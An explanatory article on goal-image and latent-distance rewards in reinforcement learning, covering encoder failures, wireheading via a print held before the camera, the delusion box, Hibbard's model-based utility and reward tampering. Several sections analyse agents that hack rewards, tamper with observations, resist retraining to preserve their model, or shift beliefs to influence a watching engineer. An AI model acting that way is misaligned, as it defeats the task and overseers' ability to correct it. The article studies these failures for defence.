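# Goals specified in learned latent spaces, and how reinforcement learning agents exploit them

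## How a goal image becomes a reward

An agent that works from camera images, such as a robot arm over a table, can take a picture as its goal. Someone photographs the table as it should look when the job is finished. A neural network converts that photograph and each new camera image into long lists of numbers, and the agent acts to bring its current list close to the photograph's list. Nobody has to write a separate scoring rule for every task or fit the objects with sensors. But the agent gets credit for matching the numbers, and they can match while the objects are still in the wrong place.

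### Rewards, policies and goals

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At every step the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next is its policy, today usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

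return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The environment provides the physics of the task, but the designer has to supply the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a carelessly designed reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well by doing something nobody intended.

A goal-conditioned agent receives the goal as an extra input, so a single policy can serve many goals, whereas an ordinary agent learns one task. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair consisting of a compact description of the target and a function that measures progress towards it. With goal images, the description is the list of numbers that the network computes from the photograph, and the function is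 a distance between lists. Whoever takes the photograph chooses only the picture, while the network and the distance determine what counts as progress towards it.

### Why not compare the pixels?

One way to reward the agent without a network is to subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel and give more reward for a smaller difference. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) reject this in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images. Suppose a small red block sits on a plain brown table, 20 cm from its position in the goal photograph. Pushing it 10 cm closer doesn't change the pixel difference, because the images still differ in one block-sized patch at the block's present position and another at its target. The difference shrinks only once the two patches begin to overlap. Meanwhile, a cloud crossing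 the window changes every pixel in the frame, and this outweighs any effect of moving the block.

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, called its embedding, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Designers hope that images of similar situations land near each other there. Nair and colleagues trained their encoder to compress each image into a short vector from which a second network could rebuild the image. Other encoders learn by predicting the hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Both kinds of training make the embedding carry a good deal of information about the scene, but neither uses the task that the robot will get later, so nothing in the training marks the block as important.

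Write z for the embedding of the current image and g for the embedding of the goal image. The most common latent-distance reward is the negative Euclidean distance between them:

r = −‖z − g‖

The reward is zero when the vectors coincide and falls as they move apart. Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

r = (z · g) / (‖z‖ ‖g‖)

It equals 1 when z and g point the same way, whatever their lengths, so halving every number in z leaves the reward untouched. A sparse version pays out only on arrival:

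r = 1 if ‖z − g‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise

In *Wish you were here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) used this last form to train simulated robot arms. The hardest task was plugging a 3.5 mm audio jack into its socket. The researchers acknowledged that a state can lie within ε of the target configuration and still be a failed insertion, so they used a separate signal from the environment to identify real successes, and drew their target goals from a growing store of end states that successful runs had reached. A smaller ε reduces false positives but also makes rewards rarer, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. The two distance rewards avoid this problem by giving some feedback at every step.

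Yu and colleagues also describe replacing geometric distance with temporal distance, a learned estimate of how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. Temporal distance suits cases where a point that looks close may take a long time to reach, such as a point on the other side of a wall between two rooms.

### Policies and planners

One way to use this distance is to train a policy on it, as Nair and colleagues did. After each action, the camera takes an image, the encoder embeds it, and the distance from that embedding to the goal embedding g sets the reward for that step. Over many episodes, the policy gradually shifts towards whatever behaviour reduces the distance. After training, the policy maps the current embedding and g to an action.

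A planner uses a world model instead of a trained policy. The world model is a network that predicts how a given series of actions will change the embedding. To choose its actions, the planner searches for the series whose predicted final embedding is closest to g. When the goal changes, the planner can run a new search without any retraining.

The planner usually searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws a few hundred random action sequences from a bell curve, uses the world model to predict where each one ends, and ranks them by distance to g. It keeps the best few, shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit them, and draws again. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action or two of the best plan, takes a new image, and searches again. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) credits this loop of predicting, scoring, acting and replanning to an architecture that the computer scientist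 Yann LeCun set out in 2022. It adds that such a world model is useful only to the extent that its embedding captures the causal structure of the task.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is one of two planners that have become the standard reference points. It uses DINOv2, an existing general-purpose image encoder, with its weights frozen. DINOv2 divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and represents each patch as a vector of 384 numbers. On top of this encoder, Zhou, Pan and colleagues trained a fairly small predictor, with about 19 million parameters, on recorded trajectories without any reward. They used the squared distance to the goal embedding as the planning cost. The system reached the goal in 98% of trials in a simulated maze and 90% in Push-T, where the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation.

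*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to physical robots. The researchers, at Meta, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and added a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They call the combination V-JEPA 2-AC. Its planner minimizes the L1 distance between the predicted and goal embeddings, which is the sum of the absolute differences between them. They tested it on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%, but when the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25%. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate goal images, one of the object in the gripper and one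 of it near its destination, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

This method was still in general use in late 2026. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that every deployed planner of this kind predicts with a trained network, then scores the prediction with a distance function written by hand afterwards. When Hu, He and colleagues built such a planner for a small robot arm, it completed 60 of 100 trials.

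### From the block to the reward

Suppose the task is to move a block to a mark on the table, and the goal photograph shows the block on the mark with the gripper resting beside it. Between the block and the reward lie three conversions:

physical state → image → embedding → distance to g

The designer cares about one part of the physical state, the block's position, which someone could measure with a ruler. The agent's reward depends only on the last item in the chain. For the reward to track the real outcome, every arrow has to preserve information about the block's position, and this can fail in four ways.

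An encoder may give the same embedding to an image with the block on the mark and an image with the block beside it. No distance function can then tell the two apart, so the agent has no reason to touch the block. In complete collapse, every image gets the same embedding. Designers guard against this during training, but these safeguards do not cover partial collapse, in which the embeddings vary but omit something the task needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness"; LeWorldModel's encoder, for example, can drop small objects from a scene. Zhou and colleagues found a milder form when they replaced DINOv2's grid of patch vectors with its single summary vector. Success in the maze fell only from 98% to 96%, but success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. They suspect that the summary loses the spatial detail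 that manipulation requires. A poorer embedding is also harder to predict from, so prediction errors may explain part of the drop, but the contrast shows that an encoder can be adequate for one task and too coarse for another.

The distances can also have the wrong scale for the task, so that the embedding contains the block's position but the position barely affects the distance. Suppose an encoder has just two outputs: ten times the gripper's distance in centimetres from its place in the goal photograph, and the block's distance in centimetres from the mark. If the gripper is exactly in place and the block is 20 cm off, the latent distance is 20. If the block is on the mark and the gripper is 3 cm off, the latent distance is 30, so the arrangement with the task undone gets the better score. A gripper that starts in its final place also has to travel 20 cm to fetch the block, which raises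 the latent distance to about 201, so an agent that maximizes this reward does well to stay still.

This fault is easy to miss because the standard check on an encoder is a probe, a small model trained to read a physical quantity from the embedding. A probe would recover the block's position from the imaginary encoder perfectly. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) shows that an object's position and orientation can remain accurately readable while barely influencing latent distance. The paper's remedy is to train the encoder so that distances between embeddings correlate with distances in the physical quantities the task depends on, which improved planning on manipulation and navigation tasks. However, somebody has to specify those quantities, which is part of the work that goal images were supposed to save.

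A third problem, encoder drift, arises when the encoder keeps learning while the agent does. Nair and colleagues first trained their encoder on images from random behaviour. An improving policy reaches places that random behaviour never did, where the embeddings may be arbitrary, so they kept training the encoder on the new images, and performance improved. But this also changes the embedding of a given image over time, so a scene that earned a high reward early in training may earn a lower one later. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid drift by freezing the encoder, but freezing also preserves any flaws in which scenes the encoder merges or how it scales the differences between them.

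Finally, the agent can alter what the camera records. The gripper might rise between the lens and the table and hide the block, and the resulting image might happen to embed close to g. An agent able to hold a print of the goal photograph in front of the lens would collect full reward from any encoder, however good, because the fault occurs before the encoder, in the first arrow. This is a form of wireheading, which means gaining reward by corrupting the reward signal or the observations behind it instead of doing the task. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing utility on a learned model of the world to try to remove the incentive for wireheading.

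### Errors of prediction

A planner can also pick a bad plan because its world model predicts the wrong future, even if the distance is perfect. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC's prediction errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. They also found the model sensitive to camera position, because when the robot's base was out of frame, it often could not infer which direction an action would move the arm. They tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

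Some experiments show how much success depends on the predictor. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on Push-T with 200 recorded trajectories and then with 18,500, and success rose from 8% to 92%. Both runs used the same encoder and distance, so the entire gain came from better prediction. Replanning also helps correct prediction errors. In a two-room environment with a door, DINO-WM succeeded in 74% of trials when it executed a whole plan without new images, and in 96% when it received new images and searched again along the way. Replanning can't correct a badly scaled distance, because each new search uses the same distance.

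Telling the two apart in a given failure takes a more direct test. *PhyLatent* (2026) returns the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and computes two costs for each candidate plan. The predicted cost, which the planner used, is the distance from the predicted embedding to g. The simulated cost is the distance to g from the embedding of the image that results from executing the plan in the simulator. If a plan that works has a low simulated cost but a high predicted cost, the error is in the predictor. If a failed plan has a lower simulated cost than a successful one, the error is in the encoder or the distance. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) runs a test that doesn't involve the predictor. It pairs each of 10,000 recorded frames with every other as state and goal, and checks whether latent distance puts the roughly 100 million pairs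 in the same order as physical distance does.

Hu, He and colleagues raised their robot arm's score from 60 to 85 out of 100 after replacing the latent distance with a cost that estimates how probable the goal is under the planned actions. Both versions used the same frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, but the predictor's training also changed, so the new cost may not explain the whole gain. In a simulated benchmark that separated the two changes, the new training raised success from 27% to 32% and the new cost raised it further to 46%. The gain from the new cost was largest, 22 points, in the third of cases where the model's forecasts disagreed most, and only 4 points where they disagreed least. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from handling uncertain futures, which a distance to one average forecast does badly, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the embeddings were well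 arranged.

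## Hibbard's proposal: utility computed on a learned model of the world

The trick with the printed goal photograph is an example of a problem that theorists had described by 2011 for any agent that can alter its own observations. In 2012, Hibbard proposed computing utility from a learned model of the world instead of directly from observations. The agent first learns the model, and its utility then depends on what the model implies about the world, such as where the block probably is.

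### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, placed an imaginary device called a delusion box between an agent and its environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part goes to the environment as usual, and the other is a program d, which the box runs on whatever the environment sends back:

o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is the observation the environment produced and o is the one that reaches the agent. At first d leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that always outputs the maximum reward.

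Their first case is an idealized reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power, whose reward arrives as part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that its environment contains a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work. Setting the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P, because the reward can't fall below zero even if there turns out to be no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

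P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1

The last term is an upper bound, reached only if honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. Suppose P is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.7. Using the box is then worth at least 0.9, and not using it is worth at most 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.73. Using the box is worth more whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.77 in this example. If the box really exists, exploration can push P as close to 1 as the agent needs, so P will eventually exceed the threshold for any agent whose honest work earns less than a perfect score. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument and don't call it a proof.

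They also consider a goal-seeking agent, which resembles an agent with a goal image because both get their score from a function of their observations. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the box can fake a successful observation in one step and reaching the goal honestly takes five, the utility is at least P/2 with the box and 1/32 without it, so cheating is better whenever P exceeds 1/16. The first agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, but the goal-seeking agent can cheat only by overwriting the observations it would otherwise use to learn about the world.

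An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations would also use the box, since it can program the box to produce a predictable sequence. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau analyse, only the one that seeks observations it can't predict avoids using the box constantly. That motive is too specialized for a robot that has to move a block.

### Utility in two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) uses his dogs as an example. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on a mental model built from past observations, and he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model less accurate. He proposes building artificial agents the same way, with utility computed on a model of the world that they learn from observations.

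The first step is to find the most probable model of the environment. Let h be the agent's history, meaning the full record of its actions and observations so far. The candidate models are programs q that could have produced the observations in response to the actions, and the agent picks

λ(h) = the q that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the history h. ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, which halves with every extra bit of program length, so a longer program must fit the data better to be chosen. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It assigns the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. After these three observations, a program three bits longer could replace it only by assigning them a probability more than eight times as high, which is impossible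 because that would exceed 1.

The second step computes utility from the chosen model. The program has internal states, some of which the agent never observes. Write z for one possible sequence of these states and u_q(h, z) for the utility the agent would have if that sequence were the true one. The utility of the history is the average over all sequences, weighted by their probability:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

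Suppose u_q is 1 when the block is on its mark and 0 otherwise. If the model gives an 80% probability that the block is on the mark, the utility is 0.8.

Holding a print of the goal photograph up to the camera doesn't raise this number, provided the model has learned what holding up a print does. The camera would then record the same image wherever the block was, so the image is no evidence about the block and the number stays at 80%. The images alone can't distinguish a finished task from a print, but the history also records that the agent lifted the print. The utility therefore has to depend on actions as well as observations.

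### Hibbard's two examples

Hibbard tests the idea on two small worlds of true-or-false variables. In the simpler one, a variable s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent normally sees s. At every step it bets on the next value, earning 1 if the bet matches s and 0 otherwise. The agent can also switch on a delusion box, which displays a value the agent chooses in place of s.

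With the box off, the agent can predict s in three steps out of four and guesses in the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it guesses every time and averages 0.5. If its utility depended on the displayed value instead, it could make the display agree with every bet and average 1.

The other world shows how a designer can refer to something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. It has three variables, s, r and v, and the agent sees only s and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, except that with 1% probability the rule gives the opposite result. The designer writes the utility function before the agent learns the model, so the designer can't refer to r by name. Instead, the function equals 1 when the agent's bet matches the environment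 variable that the agent doesn't observe.

During a training period, the agent uses a separate utility function to learn how its world works. It then searches its model for something that fits the designer's description, finds r, and switches to the real utility function. An agent that watches s can always work out r, because r is the last value of s. One step with the delusion box on adds a 1% chance of error to the next bet, and if the box stays on, the agent's bets eventually become no better than chance. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will leave the box off.

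In both of Hibbard's example worlds, the agent gains utility by guessing correctly, so an agent that can't observe the world loses utility directly. If the task is instead to move a block to a mark, a 50% chance that the block is on the mark is worth 0.5 whether or not the agent looks, and looking helps only because the agent can then choose a better action. Hibbard also concedes that in a world with no randomness, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation. So computing utility on a model removes the gain from delusion in general, but the additional penalty in his examples depends on the task and on how unpredictable the world is.

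### What the designer has to supply

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples, and he doesn't prove that some broad class of agents will avoid delusion. He points out that the designer's description might match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. The description would have failed in the second world if that world had contained two hidden variables, or none. A designer can write the model for chess in advance and refer to it directly. Hibbard says a model-based utility function is impossible for an environment about which nothing is known. He places the physical world between these cases, since designers know roughly what kinds of things it contains and can write a description such as "John Smith is healthy" for the agent to match to its model later.

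Hibbard's specifications can take many forms, including images, so a goal photograph counts as one. He assumes that the agent has an algorithm for matching specifications to its learned model, but he doesn't say how the algorithm would work. In systems that use goal images, the encoder and the distance function do this matching, so many of the ways these systems can fail involve a step that Hibbard assumes the agent can already do.

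Finding the right model is also difficult, because no known algorithm finds the best program in general. A real agent has to use one that is good enough. Even in the three-variable world, the agent could learn a wrong model by chance. If the 1% exceptions happened to occur when it placed a certain bet, it might learn that its bets affect s. Hibbard considers this very unlikely after long training, but notes that an unlimited number of such coincidences are possible.

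Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply, but model error and wireheading can be hard to tell apart. An agent whose model omits how a print affects the camera will take the faked image as evidence that the block has moved, and its utility will rise just as if it had been rewarded for the image.

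Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a problem that arises from improving the model. A learned model is approximate, so the utility computed on it only approximates what the designer intended, and both should improve with more data. But an agent that maximizes its current utility function can predict that an update will lead it to pursue something else later, so it has a reason to prevent the update.

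Hibbard's 2012 paper uses the same logic to prove that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, as long as the environment can't read or alter its program and the agent modifies itself only when that strictly increases its expected utility. Under these conditions, the agent won't edit itself to value delusions, but it also won't rewrite its utility function to correct a mistake.

His remedy in the book is to divide the work between two agents. The first takes no actions and only learns a model, by watching people interact with many separate, limited helpers. The second acts, using a utility function computed on that model. The designers decide how much data and computing power the first agent gets before the second starts acting, which gives them some control over how accurate the utility function is by then.

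### State-based utilities that still reward delusion

Hibbard's argument also depends on which part of the model the utility function refers to. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by dividing the state of the world in two. The inner state i covers everything except tampering, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The delusion d describes what the agent's sensors do to the incoming reward. If utility depends only on the inner state, the expected utility of an action a is

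V(a) = Σᵢ B(i | a) · u(i)

where B(i | a) is the probability, according to the agent, that action a leads to inner state i. The delusion has dropped out of the formula, so tampering gains the agent nothing. A chess agent that gets utility 1 for winning positions has to win. If tampering can shift the utility of a state by at most some small amount ε, then expected utility also stays within ε of its value without tampering, and the temptation remains weak.

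However, the condition of the sensors is itself part of the state of the world, and a utility function is free to depend on it. Everitt and Hutter give this example:

u(s) = d(u′(s))

Here u′ is a sensible score for the state, such as 1 for a win, and d is how the sensors currently alter that score. The resulting utility is a function of the state, as Hibbard's approach requires, but it is highest when the agent has rewired its sensors to report 1 for everything. A better world model would only help the agent do the rewiring. Hibbard replied privately that his model-based utility functions differ in spirit from functions of the inner state. Everitt and Hutter think much the same argument against wireheading applies to both.

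No designer would choose such a function, but an agent that has to learn its utility function could end up with one. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function is always consistent with the rewards the agent observes, whether or not it has tampered with them, so the agent can't rule it out from the data alone. Automatic matching could have the same result. A good enough model of a robot's surroundings includes the robot's camera, and the description "looks like this photograph" fits the modelled camera image at least as well as the modelled table. To exclude that reading, the designer must know which parts of the model represent the table and which represent the camera. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may be very hard when the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret.

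### Belief-based rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) restates Hibbard's proposal in terms closer to present-day agents. Its example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and the task is to bring a diamond to a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area.

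One tile on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. The grid holds only one real diamond, so the agent earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

One possible fix is a reward function that takes the whole history as input. It could reward the agent only for going one step up, then to the right, and then stopping, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. This works, but anyone who could write that function could have programmed the route directly. A useful reward function has to detect when the task is finished and leave the agent to find the route.

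Hibbard instead proposes computing the reward from the agent's belief state, its internal summary of all its past actions and observations. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. A predictive model uses the belief state to forecast future observations. The reward function does not receive observations such as images directly, so they affect the reward only by changing the belief state.

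On the grid, the agent can see at first where the diamond is. After it has taped on some fakes, the real diamond is hidden, but its position still helps predict later observations, because the view may clear. Training a model to predict observations therefore encourages it to track the real diamond behind the fakes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that for an agent with such beliefs, some reward function encourages it to do the task. They don't construct one, and their analysis is entirely theoretical.

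### When the model changes

A reward function that takes beliefs as input has to assume a particular way of representing them. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is in the goal area rather than outside it. One predictive model may represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1), while another that makes the same predictions may list the two states in the opposite order and represent it as (0.1, 0.9).

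Suppose the reward is the first number. Under the first model, the agent earns 0.9 for being fairly sure that the diamond is in place. If further training replaces the first model with the second, the reward for the same belief drops to 0.1. The agent can restore it to 0.9 by pushing the diamond out of the goal area until it is 90% sure that the diamond is gone. The agent then reverses its earlier work although nothing in the world has changed, which Everitt and colleagues call time-inconsistency.

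How an agent responds depends on whether it considers such changes when it plans. A "TI-considering" agent does, so it can predict that its later self, using the new model, will push the diamond out again, which counts as a loss by its present reward. It can avoid the loss by protecting its current model from change. The paper's Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, meaning that preserving it may help the agent get more reward.

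A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses each action as though its current model would also choose all later actions. In its calculations, changing the model has no effect on those actions, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a change. It therefore has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model (Claim 9). The design must also keep the agent from assuming that its later selves will treat their new models as a source of information about the world.

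Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed. If it could change, a TI-considering agent might accept a new model as long as the reward function changed to match. The claims also assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and the beliefs it produces affect the world only through the agent's actions. If an engineer watched the agent's beliefs on a screen and reacted to them, the agent might gain by changing its model to influence the engineer.

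Designers must thus choose between an agent that may resist retraining and one that lets retraining corrupt its goal. Claim 9 removes the agent's own motive to interfere with the model, but ordinary training can still cause the swap from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

### Carrying a utility function over to a new model

One possible solution is to translate the utility function whenever the model changes. A year before Hibbard's paper, de Blanc (2011) tried this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His opening example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything.

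de Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state x is U(φ(x)). The map may be uncertain, in which case it assigns each new state a set of probabilities over old states and the agent takes the average utility. To find a good φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map in the opposite direction. The procedure translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It makes the same comparison starting from the old model, checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

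He tried it on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four locations and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can observe whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs from random starting points, the program matched the two ends to the old ends, the second location to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle location about equally between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the original goal.

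The corridor example is favourable because the agent's sensors identify the end of the corridor in both models. If the original goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same map would give the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the middle one a utility of about 0.5. It is unclear whether that is the right translation. In the diamond example, de Blanc's method would undo the swap, because it ignores the order in which a model lists its states and compares only how they behave. It would fail if the two states behaved identically and produced the same observations. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, so it doesn't apply to the continuous latent space of an image encoder, and the computation becomes intractable for large models.

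More recently, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examined when translation is possible. It considers two agents whose models make identical predictions but use different internal variables, called latents. If one agent's latent accounts for all the statistical dependence between two parts of the data and can be determined from either part alone, it is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one portion gives no further information about the molecules in another.

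Part of this result applies to the block on the table. Suppose two cameras film the table and either view is enough to locate the block. By Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem, any latent that explains everything the two views have in common must determine the block's position. If the model changes, the new latent still determines the position as long as it also explains everything the views share. But the theorem guarantees only that some function recovers the position from the new latent. Someone still has to find that function, and the old reward function won't compute it from the new latent.

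### Conditions for the proposal to work

A reward computed on an agent's beliefs leads to the intended behaviour if the beliefs draw on the agent's history, they contain the facts the task depends on, the reward function decodes them correctly, and their meaning stays the same over time.

History matters because a single observation may not reveal tampering. A view of four taped-on diamonds could look exactly like a view of four real ones, and the agent could tell them apart only from the record of where it has been. The latent-distance rewards described so far compare the goal with an embedding of the current image. Whether such rewards can count as belief-based is discussed after the individual cases.

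The second condition depends partly on the environment. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so it can't show whether the task is done if no observation ever reveals this. Training on prediction also encourages the model to represent only facts that could affect a future observation. If the fake diamonds could never come off the lens, this training would give the model little incentive to retain information about what was behind them. Everitt and colleagues note that the reward function can help by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the agent an incentive to check.

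The third condition can fail even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. If the reward function gives high reward for belief states that don't represent success, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states, without deceiving itself. Everitt and colleagues say that the reward function must interpret the beliefs accurately, but they leave open how to build one that does. They suggest that experiments may show whether it is easier to design rewards based on histories or on beliefs, and whether training can make beliefs more transparent.

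Everitt and colleagues argue that if the agent doesn't tamper with its predictive model, the relation between states and beliefs stays fixed, so the beliefs remain interpretable in principle. This holds only if nobody else changes the model either. An agent that keeps learning needs a reward function that changes along with its beliefs, and without that adjustment, encoder drift occurs.

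## Reinforcement learning with imagined goals: reward from an image autoencoder

The latent-distance reward that Nair and colleagues used in 2018 is part of a method called reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), which has no belief state or world model. The robot practises before anyone gives it a task, so it needs a supply of goals and a way to score itself on each. A single variational autoencoder provides both.

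### The variational autoencoder

For each image s, the encoder outputs a bell curve over embeddings, with a mean μᵢ(s) and a standard deviation σᵢ(s) for each coordinate i. Training draws a random vector z from this bell curve, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from z. Both networks learn by minimizing

loss = −E[log p(s | z)] + β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the reconstruction loss. Here p(s | z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original pixels, so the term is small when the rebuilt image resembles the original. In the second term, q(z | s) is the encoder's bell curve, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far it departs from the prior, a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one coordinate, the divergence is

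½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. An encoder that output those values for every image would incur no penalty, but its embeddings would carry no information about the images. The second term therefore penalizes the encoder for putting information in the embeddings, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nair and colleagues used β = 5 and found that values between about 1 and 10 worked.

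The random draw forces neighbouring vectors to decode to similar images, and the pull towards the prior keeps the embeddings clustered around zero. A vector drawn from the prior should therefore decode to a plausible scene. The embeddings don't match the prior exactly, so the researchers fitted a new bell curve to the embeddings of the training images and drew from that instead. Once the autoencoder is trained, RIG uses the mean μ(s) as the image's embedding and ignores σ(s).

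### Practising on imagined goals

The robot first moves at random while the camera collects images, 100 for a simple reaching task in simulation and 10,000 for the others. The autoencoder is trained on these images. Each practice episode then starts with an imagined goal, a vector g drawn from the fitted bell curve, so nobody has to photograph a goal. As the robot follows its policy toward g, it stores the embedding z before each action, the action, the embedding z′ after it, and g.

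From these records the agent learns a value function Q(z, a, g), which estimates the return from taking action a when the goal is g. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(z′, a′, g), where r = −‖z′ − g‖

and the policy learns to choose actions with high values. After practice, g comes from a real goal photograph.

Collecting data on a robot takes time, so RIG reuses each record with other goals. A push moves a puck the same way whatever the robot's goal was, so the agent can replace the goal in a record and recompute the reward. An earlier method, hindsight experience replay (HER), takes the replacement goals from situations the robot reached later in the same episode. RIG takes half of them from there and half from the fitted bell curve. In a simulated pushing task, this mixture beat either source alone by a large margin.

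### From probability to distance

Nair and colleagues wanted a justification for using distance as the reward, and they found one in the encoder's bell curve. The log probability density that the encoder assigns to the goal embedding g, given the current image s, is

log q(g | s) = −½ Σᵢ (gᵢ − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ(s)² − Σᵢ ln σᵢ(s) + constant

The first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the current embedding and the goal. This is the squared Euclidean distance with the gap in each coordinate first divided by the encoder's uncertainty about that coordinate. If the reward is the negative Mahalanobis distance, a higher reward means a higher probability that the current image has the goal's embedding.

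The paper's version of this formula leaves out the second sum, which is harmless if σ is the same for every image. If σ varies, the agent can shorten the Mahalanobis distance without approaching the goal, by finding images for which the encoder outputs a large σ.

In the end the researchers set every σ to 1, which gives plain Euclidean distance, because it worked better. They suspect that very small values of σ produced enormous rewards and made learning unstable. A gap of 0.5 in a coordinate counts as 10 when σ = 0.05, but only as 0.5 when σ = 1. They argue that both rewards have the same effect, since both bring z towards g. Both distances reach zero at the same point, but they can rank arrangements that fall short of the goal differently. An agent that can't match the puck and the arm at once will favour whichever has more weight. Under Euclidean distance those weights come from the autoencoder's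 training, and another training run may produce different ones.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

In simulation, a seven-joint Sawyer arm had to reach a point, push one or two pucks, open a door, or pick up a ball. Nair and colleagues compared RIG with three earlier methods, which they adapted to work with goal images. One measured distance in the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder rather than a variational one. Another used an autoencoder designed to extract the positions of features in the image, and the third was HER with a reward based on pixel differences. An "oracle" agent received the true object positions as input, and its reward was computed from them.

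Over five runs per task, RIG consistently beat all three earlier methods and came close to the oracle. With two pucks, RIG did better than the oracle, probably because the oracle agent got stuck in local optima of its reward. However, the error measure included the arm's distance from its own target, so an agent could lower its error somewhat without touching a puck.

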